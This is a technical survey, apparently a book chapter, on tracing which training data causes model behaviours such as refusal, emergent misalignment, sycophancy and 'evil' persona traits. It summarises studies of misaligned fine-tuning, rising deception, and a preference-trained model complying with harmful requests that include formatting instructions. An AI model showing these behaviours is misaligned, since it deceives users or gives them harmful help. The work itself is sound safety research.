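One way to avoid sampling is to measure the probability of a stock phrase on every prompt. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use the log-probability of "I can't" on thousands of prompts as a measure of refusal in a 3-billion-parameter model. The model refused about 63% of harmful prompts, yet the phrase was extremely improbable even on prompts it refused. A predicted log-probability of about −28 best separated refusal from compliance. They also added "I can't provide this." to the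 start of their refusal training examples, so those examples may influence the phrase more than they influence refusals worded differently.

A phrase's gradient also depends on where the phrase appears, so it is safer to use replies sampled from the model than to insert the phrase by hand. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* trained a model to produce a nonsense word and compared two query gradients with the gradient of the word in training-style replies. When the query used the word where the model actually wrote it, the cosine was 0.11 to 0.30. When the researchers placed the word at the start of a reply themselves, the cosine was between −0.11 and 0.00.

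### Centring scores within each prompt

Some prompts get worse replies than others. Suppose two replies to an easy prompt score 8 and 6 for alignment, and two replies to a hard one score 3 and 1. Weighting each reply by its score minus the overall mean of 4.5 gives both replies to the easy prompt positive weights, +3.5 and +1.5. A training example that makes both more probable, perhaps because it concerns the same topic, would then appear to improve alignment. Subtracting each prompt's own mean instead gives each pair weights of +1 and −1, so the topic's effect cancels.

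Like the baseline in the previous section, centring within prompts only reduces noise. For a yes-or-no behaviour with probability p on a given prompt, the exact gradient is

∇p = p(1 − p) × (mean ∇log p(y | x) over replies that show the behaviour − mean over replies that don't)

The measurement is therefore a contrast between two groups of the model's own replies, with the same p(1 − p) weight as expected accuracy.

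### Prompts with large gradients

A few prompts with large gradients can dominate the average. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found this when selecting training data for seven benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, had much higher average influence scores than the logic benchmark, so the standard selection rule favoured examples for MMLU, but the resulting models often did no better on it than models trained on random data. Short answers partly explained the high scores when comparing whole benchmarks, but answer length and influence were almost uncorrelated across individual questions.

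To correct for this, they subtract the mean from each query's scores and divide by the standard deviation. With 10% of the data selected, this raised the average benchmark result from 45.0 to 45.6. *ICONS* (2025), which selects data for vision-language models, also found that the scale of the scores, and even the sign of their mean, differed between tasks. Instead, it counts how many tasks "vote" for each training example.

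Other selection rules don't average scores. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that ranks each example by its highest similarity to any query. This rule consistently did worse than the alternatives, probably because the examples it chose suited only some of the queries. Taking the best remaining example for each query in turn worked well for small selections, but not with a second pool of data. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) also preferred taking turns to averaging scores across tasks.

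The data in these studies was meant to teach several skills, so it made sense to give every skill a share. But a disposition is an average by definition, and a large gradient often means that a small change to the model would change its behaviour on that prompt. Rescaling every gradient to the same length would also amplify prompts whose gradients are mostly noise, so the plain average is the better default. If the top examples change greatly after rescaling, a few prompts probably determined the original ranking.

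### Tracing emergent misalignment to bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind of measurement. It studies emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. The main model, OLMo 3 7B, was fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and separately on wrong automotive and educational advice.

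They sampled ten replies to each of 44 prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" and "If you were ruler of the world, what would you do?" A second model, Qwen 3 32B, graded each reply from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). They subtracted each prompt's mean grade from the grades of its replies and weighted the replies' gradients by the results, as in the estimate above. They then computed influence with EK-FAC and with the cosine similarity between gradients.

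To check the scores, they removed a fifth of the career examples and fine-tuned again, with 12 runs for each selection. A reply counted as misaligned if its grade was below 3.

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% that most increased misalignment, by influence | about 40% |
| The 20% that least increased it, by influence | almost 55% |
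| The 20% most harmful, according to WildGuard | little change |
| The 20% least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing influential examples had a modest effect, probably because the data were so redundant. Training on a random 5% produced about as much misalignment as training on everything. Paulo and colleagues found larger differences when they trained on small slices of the data. Training on the tenth with the highest influence scores gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the lowest-scoring tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. Between these extremes, the rate mostly rose with influence, so the ranking was informative there too.

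The highest-ranked examples included advice to a digital strategist to avoid all formal education and post on social media at random. The lowest-ranked included a suggestion that a software engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course. A rubric graded each example on how wrong and overconfident it was. Its scores correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting data by the rubric changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

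Part of the effect came from how well the model learned the narrow task. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad advice within the training domain, from about 95% to just under 80%. The scores may therefore have picked out examples that teach bad advice efficiently, as well as any that particularly help it spread beyond that domain.

#### Harmful examples and influential ones

Paulo and colleagues also trained on a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. EK-FAC's AUC was 0.9171. Removing the top fifth of examples ranked by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, although it removed fewer bad examples. EK-FAC's advantage was much clearer when all the advice was bad and a filter had to distinguish degrees of influence.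 WildGuard's probabilities were not calibrated for this, and a better harmfulness score might narrow the gap.

#### Different prompts and different models

Rankings based on 22 or 36 of the 44 prompts predicted misalignment about as well as rankings based on all of them. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because the evaluation still used all 44 prompts, including those used to produce the rankings. The 44 prompts also include near-duplicates, such as two questions about scuba diving without training and two about making money quickly.

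In a second, more convincing test, Paulo's team divided the prompts into everyday advice, safety, and questions about the model's persona and worldview. Rankings based on one group predicted misalignment on the other two almost as well as on that group itself.

Rankings transferred less well between models. All the Qwen and Llama models tested became misaligned on the same data, and filtering by each model's own scores worked to some extent for each. For automotive advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, but some correlations for career and educational advice were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own, and models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families. An analyst should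 therefore compute the gradient on the model in question whenever its weights are available.

### One rate can hide several tendencies

The judge in this study graded "alignment with human values", which covers dangerous medical advice as well as hostility to humans. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much such a broad grade misses. Their benchmark, EMERGE, scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination, on 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and compared the eight behaviour scores with the misalignment rate on a standard set of eight questions.

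The single rate tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but left 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with matching rates, the median gap on the behaviour where each pair differed most was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Resampling the test items for one model produced a gap of 0.07. Models trained on one set of incorrect mathematics had an average rate of zero on the standard questions, even though deception had risen by 0.31.

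If φ is the single rate, training examples that cause deception may rank low because few prompts give the model a chance to deceive. An example that increases deception and reduces sycophancy could score zero. The group test by Paulo and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it divided the prompts by topic and used the same broad grade throughout.

A better approach is to score each behaviour with its own rubric, compute one ranking per behaviour and compare them. *Concept Influence* likewise filters separately for an "evil" trait and for sycophancy. If the rankings largely agree, averaging the scores loses little, but the weights need attention. Domingues and colleagues express each change as a share of the room left for an increase:

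Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Because the original model is fixed, this multiplies each behaviour's influence scores for fine-tuning data by 1/(1 − rate before fine-tuning). Deception started at rates between 0.46 and 0.70, so its multiplier would be 1.9 to 3.3, compared with about 1 for a behaviour that was originally rare.

Fine-tuning can also make replies incoherent, and a judge may grade nonsense as misaligned. EMERGE scores coherence separately and excludes incoherent replies. Without a similar step, training examples that only make the model incoherent could rank among the causes of its harmfulness.

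### When the behaviour is rare

Centring leaves a prompt with no weight when all its replies score alike. For a yes-or-no behaviour with probability p, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the chance of this as

p^k + (1 − p)^k

The chance that a prompt contributes anything is therefore about kp when p is small, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. With ten replies to each of 44 prompts, a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time leaves about 40 prompts with no weight, so the ranking depends on four or five bad replies. Paulo's team avoided this by sampling from the fine-tuned model, which misbehaved 45% of the time, whereas the original model gave aligned replies more than 95% of the time.

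For a given average rate, variation between prompts can only increase the share that are uninformative, as Nie and colleagues prove. If every prompt has p = 0.1, ten samples leave 35% of prompts uninformative. If one prompt in ten always triggers the behaviour and the others never do, the average rate is the same but every prompt is uninformative. On school mathematics problems with two sampled answers each, Nie and colleagues found that 90% were uninformative, compared with 56% predicted from the average success rate.

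In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), training with centred scores on 30 safety prompts taught the model nothing, so the researchers switched to 1,000. The likely cause is prompts whose replies all received the same score, but this is unconfirmed because the researchers did not record how many such prompts there were.

Replacing the prompt's mean with a fixed threshold gives every reply a nonzero weight. Nie's team found that this greatly improved training with small groups. A fixed threshold is riskier for a single attribution estimate, because if all ten replies are bad, the ranking mostly reflects what those ten texts have in common.

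Extremely rare behaviours need a different sampling method. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 samples per request, 74% had produced at least one harmful reply. If a behaviour appears in one reply in 10,000, a design with 440 replies has only a 4% chance of including at least one instance.

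Angell and colleagues solve this with the reweighted sampling from the previous section, drawing replies from a version of the model steered towards harmful ones. They keep the sampling distribution close to the original model's by blending the two models' next-token probabilities, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The same weights would work for ∇φ, but Angell and colleagues estimated only probabilities. An analyst should check whether removing the most heavily weighted replies changes the ranking.

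They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could alter the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million for one question about spreading xenophobia, but 0.19 for a paraphrase. If the analyst averages the two probabilities, nearly all of the gradient comes from the paraphrase. That is appropriate for tracing most of the harmful replies. The analyst can instead average log J(x), which gives equal weight to each prompt's proportional change but requires accurate estimates of even the smallest probabilities.

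### Shared formats and reused prompts

If every prompt asks for advice, the top training examples may be about giving advice. Including stories, code, conversations and direct questions in the prompt set reduces this risk. Centring can't remove a difference in form, such as length, that accompanies the difference in quality. Correlating grades with reply length within each prompt would reveal a difference in length. In the bad-advice study, ranking training examples by length predicted little about misalignment, so length alone can't explain the study's results.

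Another useful control is to rank training steps by the size of their gradients, without using the behaviour at all. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, this ranking found the steps responsible for a planted behaviour at more than four times the chance rate, about as well as any method that targeted the behaviour. A disposition ranking should beat this control before anyone interprets its top examples.

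Using the same prompts to choose training data and to test the result exaggerates success. The analyst may also have tried several judges, weightings and sample counts, and kept whichever worked best on those prompts. Under simplifying assumptions, Nayak and colleagues derive a bound on test loss that includes the distance between the query prompts and the test prompts, which no selection of training data can reduce.

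The safest approach is to divide the prompts into three sets: one for computing the gradient, one for choosing settings and one for the final retraining test. The prompts should be divided by topic, since a random split puts paraphrases of the same question in different sets. For emergent misalignment, the test prompts should also fall outside the fine-tuning domain, as EMERGE requires. One of the 44 prompts in the bad-advice study comes from a software developer whose manager is threatening a performance plan. If a model trained on bad career advice answers that prompt badly, the answer doesn't show that misalignment has spread beyond the training domain.

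## Measuring an internal representation of a trait

All the measurement functions so far depend on what a model writes. An analyst can instead measure how strongly the model represents a trait internally while it processes a text. At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Traits such as "evil" or sycophancy often correspond to a direction v in the space of these activations, and text that shows the trait has activations lying further along v. The measurement function is then a dot product:

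φ = v · a_ℓ(x)

Here a_ℓ(x) stands for the activations at layer ℓ on a text x. This φ is differentiable and does not depend directly on the probability of any particular wording.

### Finding the direction

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use a common recipe:

1. Write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and sample replies to both.
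2. Have a judge score every reply for the trait and for coherence, and discard the replies that fail.
3. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply.
4. Subtract the average for the suppressing prompt from the average for the eliciting one.

The result is called a persona vector. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to separate two kinds of text by their activations, and its weights give a similar direction v. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no examples of the trait, is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from many thousands, each with its own direction. The analyst then looks for a feature that activates most strongly on texts that show the trait.

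The method for extracting a trait's direction can fail when the model refuses to display the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovers directions in such cases by using a vector from a related fine-tuned model, so a failed extraction does not show that the model lacks the representation.

### From Concept Influence to a vector filter

*Concept Influence* puts this φ into the influence formula, and the resulting method has the same name. For x, the researchers take replies that the fine-tuned model wrote to the test prompts and that a judge rated highest for the trait. Only the query gradient changes:

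I_v(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where ∇φ = J_xᵀ v

The Jacobian J_x lists how each activation on x changes with each parameter. Parameters above layer ℓ don't affect φ. The experiments measure φ at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the scores don't capture training's changes to later layers.

Four simplifications turn this into a much cheaper method:

1. **Replace H with the identity matrix.** This drops the curvature correction. The score becomes vᵀMg, where g = −∇_a L(z) is the direction in which training pushes the activations on the training text z, and M = J_x J_zᵀ describes how that push carries over to x.
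2. **Replace M with the identity matrix.** The score becomes v · g, which no longer depends on x at all.
3. **Replace g with a difference between two replies.** The score becomes v · [a(training reply) − a(model's own reply)], with both replies following the same training prompt. This is the projection difference, which an earlier paper on persona vectors had proposed.
4. **Drop the model's own reply.** What remains, v · a(training reply), is the vector filter.

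The second step assumes that pushing the activations on one text moves those on every other text in the same way. Suppose v = (1, 0) and a training example pushes its own activations along (0, 1). If M is the identity, as this step assumes, the score is 0. If the first row of M is (1, 0.4), the score is 0.4, because updating the parameters on this example moves the activations on other texts towards the trait.

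The third step is closer to an analogy than a derivation. The replacement would be exact if training minimised half the squared distance between the two sets of activations, but training minimises cross-entropy on tokens. The paper also omits the leading minus from the formulas, which would reverse the sign of the projection difference.

The fourth step removes any allowance for what the model would have written anyway. Three training replies might have these values:

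| Training reply | Vector filter | Model's own reply | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's speech, in answer to a request for one | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Politely worded but dangerous medical advice | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A recipe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The vector filter ranks the speech first, although the model already writes such speeches on request. The projection difference ranks the medical advice first.

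For 1,000 training examples, ordinary influence took 1,161 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to fit the curvature. The projection difference took 142 seconds, most of it spent generating the model's own replies, and the vector filter took 57.

### Filtering data for "evil" and sycophancy

The main experiments used four fine-tuning datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had a judge grade its replies.

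On Qwen, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced "evil" replies more than removing those that ordinary influence ranked highest, on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% could make the model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset gave roughly ten times that.

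The faster versions did well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with medical advice and opinions. On those two datasets, the projection difference did best for sycophancy. On the mathematics mistakes, however, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. A typical example in this dataset gives half of 48 as 96. Nothing in that text is cruel, so its activations are unlikely to lie along an "evil" direction, even if training on it makes the model worse. An analyst who suspects such an indirect cause should not use the vector filter to shorten the list before running a slower method.

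Ordinary influence was a fairly weak baseline here because it measured the wording of at most five replies. The paper does not test the judge-weighted average over many replies that Paulo and colleagues used for emergent misalignment. Some of the advantage may therefore come from not depending on the wording of a few replies, which averaging over more replies might also achieve.

One example shows how much a response's wording can affect attribution. Asked how to get revenge, a fine-tuned model recommended a black-market weapon and added remarks about identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by sparse-autoencoder features and compared the most influential groups. The top groups under ordinary influence involved legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those under Concept Influence involved slavery, conspiracy theories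 and criminality and came mostly from the misaligned half of the data. The paper also reports that the top feature under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature under ordinary influence, but that ratio means little because the first score is a change in an activation and the second is a change in a log-probability.

The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the best result, with the same instruction score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may be partly due to training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount used.

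### Scoring training stages for sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector filter to investigate where sycophancy enters training. It covers three open model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish checkpoints and most of the training data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies. After this stage and before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training, as measured by three behavioural tests.

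The direction comes from 450 multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion. It is the average difference in activations between the answer that agrees with the user and the one that does not. Each training text's score is its average activation along this direction, minus the average for all the training data.

Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3. Preference data scored slightly higher in OLMo 3, and fine-tuning data scored slightly higher in Tülu 3. But fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models are exposed to more sycophancy during fine-tuning, though they say the scores are not causal evidence.

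Another problem with comparing the stages is that the stage averages count only the preferred replies, while preference training learns from the difference between preferred and rejected ones. The preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so preference training also pushes the model along this direction. The fine-tuning scores don't subtract the scores of what the model would have written before fine-tuning.

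The top datasets also raise doubts. They contain arithmetic problems about invented people and summaries of friendly emails. A typical example is calculating what a Mr. Johnson will pay to take three children swimming. Yang and colleagues note that such texts often contain words like "pleased" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone. The behavioural tests are better evidence for the paper's main claim than these scores.

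### Tracing a behaviour that preference training introduced

A direction is easier to trust when it comes from the behaviour itself. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied an unintended fault in OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused these requests before that stage.

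They took 150 such prompts, ran the old refusal and the new harmful reply through the earlier checkpoint, and used the average difference in activations as the probe. They computed a vector for each training pair in the same way, subtracting the rejected reply's activations from the preferred reply's, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe. In most of the top pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

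They then changed the training data and repeated preference training:

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected replies in the top 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the replies | 84% |

The first two changes reduced the behaviour more when guided by the probe than when guided by a toxicity judge or by LESS, a gradient method, although the judge and LESS did better when only a few pairs were removed. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. Swapping labels slightly lowered accuracy on school mathematics, and both filtering and swapping made the model refuse harmless requests a little more often.

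### When the direction is not the cause

The main objection to all these methods is that v may accompany a behaviour without causing it. The training examples that raise φ may then not be the ones that change what the model does.

Even with a well-chosen direction, φ can increase without the model showing the trait more often, because φ measures activations on a fixed text. For example, training a model to recognise and refuse cruelty could raise its "evil" activation when it reads a cruel reply, while making it less likely to write one.

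Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the objection. From the sparse-autoencoder features that became more or less active when fine-tuning made a model misaligned, they picked about 30 candidates per model whose descriptions seemed relevant. They then steered with each candidate by adding its direction to the activations while the model wrote, and only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment. How much a feature's activity had changed did not predict how well it steered.

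Some features did have a large effect. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of its replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after misaligned fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 such features, which amounts to a vector filter. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents raised that feature's activation for 21 of the 23.

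But the models did not become reliably misaligned. For three features, the researchers turned documents into prompts and replies, keeping the human-written content. In the worst case, 4.6% of the resulting model's replies were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new prompts and replies based on the same documents, up to 10.4% of replies were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0% misaligned replies.

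The content therefore mattered, but activating the right feature was not enough. The web texts may have failed because they did not read like an assistant's replies, or because they lacked something typical of machine-written text. The vector filter can't detect either problem because it doesn't measure how training on one kind of text transfers to another.

### Checking the direction and the ranking

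The first check is to steer the model by both adding and subtracting the direction v. Adding v shows whether it can produce the behaviour, and subtracting it from the trained model shows whether the behaviour there depends on it. A direction that can produce a behaviour may not be needed for it. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it from models that fine-tuning had misaligned.

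The judge should grade freely written replies, because multiple-choice answers can be misleading. Yang and colleagues found that strong steering towards sycophancy made models answer "Agree" even when the sycophantic answer was "Disagree". On 20 open-ended prompts, the same kind of steering raised SmolLM3's sycophancy score from 23 to 50, while random directions of equal size raised it by 4 on average. For OLMo 3, adding the direction they used for scoring had almost no effect, but subtracting it lowered the score from 27 to 16.

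A direction can steer a model successfully without being the only one that does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from very early in pretraining could steer the finished model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Two directions that far apart could rank training examples quite differently. An analyst should therefore extract v again from prompts in another format and check whether the same examples rank highest. Yang and colleagues' second direction closely matched their first, but it came from questions in the same format, so the two may share a bias.

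The decisive check is a retraining test that grades the new model's replies. Testing only whether φ has moved is not enough, because most of Vetter and colleagues' fine-tuned models would have passed that test.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports a case where the internal measurement and the behaviour did change together. Its φ was the strength of induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In models of up to 160 million parameters, removing at most 10% of the training samples, chosen by influence on φ, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating those samples sped it up. The models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt changed along with the heads. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect.

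## Measuring reasoning steps, final answers or both

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they give a final answer. An analyst can measure the trace, the answer, or both together, and the three choices can bring very different training documents to the top. Let c be the trace and a the answer. By the chain rule of probability,

log p(c, a | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(a | x, c)

The loss on a whole completion is the loss on the trace plus the loss on the answer given that trace, so a document's score on the completion is also the sum of its scores on those two parts. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses this summed loss as a training objective and reports accuracy separately for answers, traces and full sequences.

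### Why the trace dominates

Suppose a reasoning trace has 60 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.82, and the model then gives its one-token answer a probability of 0.99. The trace carries 12 nats of information and the answer carries 0.01, less than a thousandth of the total. The gradients are similarly unequal, because the factors of 1 − p that scale them add up to 10.9 for the trace and 0.01 for the answer. A document of worked solutions that raises the log-odds of every trace token by 0.01 would therefore score 0.11 on the completion, while a document that states the answer and raises its log-odds by 5 would score only 0.05.

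Measuring only the final answer, log p(a | x, c), excludes the trace's wording from the measurement, but it leaves little to explain because the trace often already states the result. In the arithmetic problems of *MathaMAGICal*, for example, the last step might give 40, which the final answer then repeats. The training documents that score highly on that answer would mainly be ones that teach the model to copy. Switching to log-odds would make the gradient larger, but it would still be a gradient for copying.

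### The answer's probability over all traces

Neither part of the sum measures how likely the model is to reach the answer in the first place. That probability adds up every trace the model might write:

p(a | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(a | x, c)

With φ = log p(a | x), and using ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient is

∇φ = Σ_c ∇[p(c | x) p(a | x, c)] / p(a | x) = Σ_c p(c | x, a) [∇log p(c | x) + ∇log p(a | x, c)]

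Here p(c | x, a) = p(c | x) p(a | x, c) / p(a | x) is the probability that the model wrote trace c, given that it ended with answer a. The bracketed term is the gradient of a whole completion, so ∇φ is the average of that gradient over the traces that lead to the answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for cases where the trace fully determines the answer. The averaging is the same as for paraphrases of a claim, with traces in place of wordings.

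Suppose that a model solves a problem by a sound method half the time and by a shortcut the other half. It gives answer a with probability 0.99 after the sound method and 0.2 after the shortcut, so its overall probability of a is 0.595. The model also has two equally likely ways of wording the sound method. The analyst is looking at an output that used the first wording, and each of three training documents raises one log-odds by 1:

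| Training document | Trace | Answer given this trace | Answer over all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the first wording over the second | +0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Favours the sound method over the shortcut | +0.50 | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| Supports answer a after any trace | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.14 |

The trace score is the same for the document about wording and the document about method. The score on the answer given this trace doesn't detect either of them, and it barely detects the document that supports the answer, because the answer was already nearly certain after this trace. Only the last column shows that the method mattered and the wording didn't.

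### Estimating it from samples

An analyst can estimate the gradient by sampling N complete outputs and averaging the gradients of those that end in answer a. A result in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* implies that this estimate is, on average, 1 − (1 − p)^N times the true gradient, where p is the probability of the answer. For an answer with p = 0.01, this factor is 0.10 with ten samples and 0.63 with a hundred. The factor does not affect the expected ranking for one prompt, but in a sum over prompts it gives too little weight to rarely reached answers.

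The same paper reduces noise by subtracting a baseline, the average gradient of all N samples. As with sampled paraphrases, the wording of the particular traces still affects the estimate somewhat. In the example, the document about wording has a true score of zero, but its estimate from four successful samples has a standard error of 0.23. A hundred successful samples would reduce that to about 0.05.

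Placing the answer directly after the prompt, with no trace, is not a valid shortcut because it measures the probability of answering without reasoning, which may be close to zero for a model that always reasons first. Every arithmetic-trained model in *MathaMAGICal* scored 0% in an answer-only format because they went back to writing out the steps.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes using the average of log p(a | x, c) over sampled traces, which is easier to estimate. This average is never higher than log p(a | x), and the two are equal when every trace gives the answer the same probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the gradient of this average has one term for the trace and one for the answer. The average is less suitable for attribution when traces that give the answer almost no probability dominate it. If the shortcut in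 the example gave the answer a probability of one in a million instead of 0.2, the overall probability would fall only from 0.595 to 0.495, but the average logarithm would fall from −0.81 to −6.9.

### Reasoning and factual recall in Ruis and colleagues

The best-known attribution study of reasoning measured influence on whole completions. Ruis and colleagues wanted to know whether models reason by retrieving memorised answers or by applying procedures learned from many documents. For two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the completions for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. In the reasoning questions, both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations. The models could solve each kind of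 reasoning question at least 80% of the time.

| Result | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope queries with a document showing how to calculate a slope in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Pairs of slope queries that correlated more than any slope query did with a query of another kind | 120 of 190 | 138 of 190 |
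| Average correlation between two factual queries | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Each correlation compares the scores of all 5 million documents on two queries. A high value means that the same documents tended to help or hurt on both. Individual documents also had less influence per nat on reasoning completions than on factual ones, and this influence varied less from query to query. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is unlike retrieval and draws on procedural knowledge from documents that show how to solve a type of problem.

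For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, a search found documents outside the top 500 that contained the answer to at least one reasoning step, so the answers were not simply missing from the data. In a wider count for the smaller model, 9 of 43 documents that answered a reasoning step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 documents that answered a factual question. For the larger model, the counts were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17, too few documents to show much of a difference.

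#### How far the measurement shaped the contrast

The measurement probably exaggerated the contrast. A completion about a slope states a formula, substitutes the coordinates, simplifies the result and repeats the question. Once the model has written "(19 − 62) / (95 − 94)", it is probably almost certain of the digits that follow, so a document containing that subtraction can add little to the score. A factual completion is usually only a sentence or two, so the fact can make up more of what is measured. Ruis and colleagues also searched for answers to intermediate steps, but documents containing those answers can add little for the same reason.

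Their own analysis also supports this. They found that the numbers in a completion hardly affected the correlations, and they suggest that attention layers, which their method leaves out, may handle the numbers. The numbers would also have little effect if the model predicted them confidently, and we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

Formatting also contributed. Two slope completions from the larger model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two from the smaller model that had the same answer, −22, but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. To rule out superficial similarity, Ruis and colleagues added control questions such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For the smaller model, the scores for this question had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for real slope questions, compared with 0.32 among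 real slope questions. A shared topic is therefore not enough to explain the higher correlation. But the control completion contains no calculation, so it can't show whether that correlation comes from knowledge of a procedure or from the habit of writing one out in a certain form. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to superficial features for linear equations, where only 34 of 190 pairs exceeded the highest correlation with other kinds of query.

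The most convincing evidence for procedural knowledge is the highly influential documents themselves. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line, which looks nothing like the model's prose. We can reasonably conclude that models learn how to write solutions from documents that demonstrate the method. The claim that they do not retrieve the answers is weaker, because φ made documents containing those answers unlikely to rank highly. Scoring the digits in each step by their log-odds, or scoring the final answer over all traces, would be a fairer test.

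### Mathematics and code at the level of sentences and tokens

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, studied fine-tuning data instead of pretraining data. They used the average log-likelihood of 100 correct responses as a proxy for accuracy. This score does not separate a response's reasoning from its final answer, so when responses include long reasoning traces, it mostly measures the likelihood of the traces.

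They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on short mathematical solutions and coding tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 long traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In both cases, code examples helped with mathematics and vice versa. With the long traces, difficult mathematical and coding problems influenced mathematics most, while easy coding tasks influenced code most.

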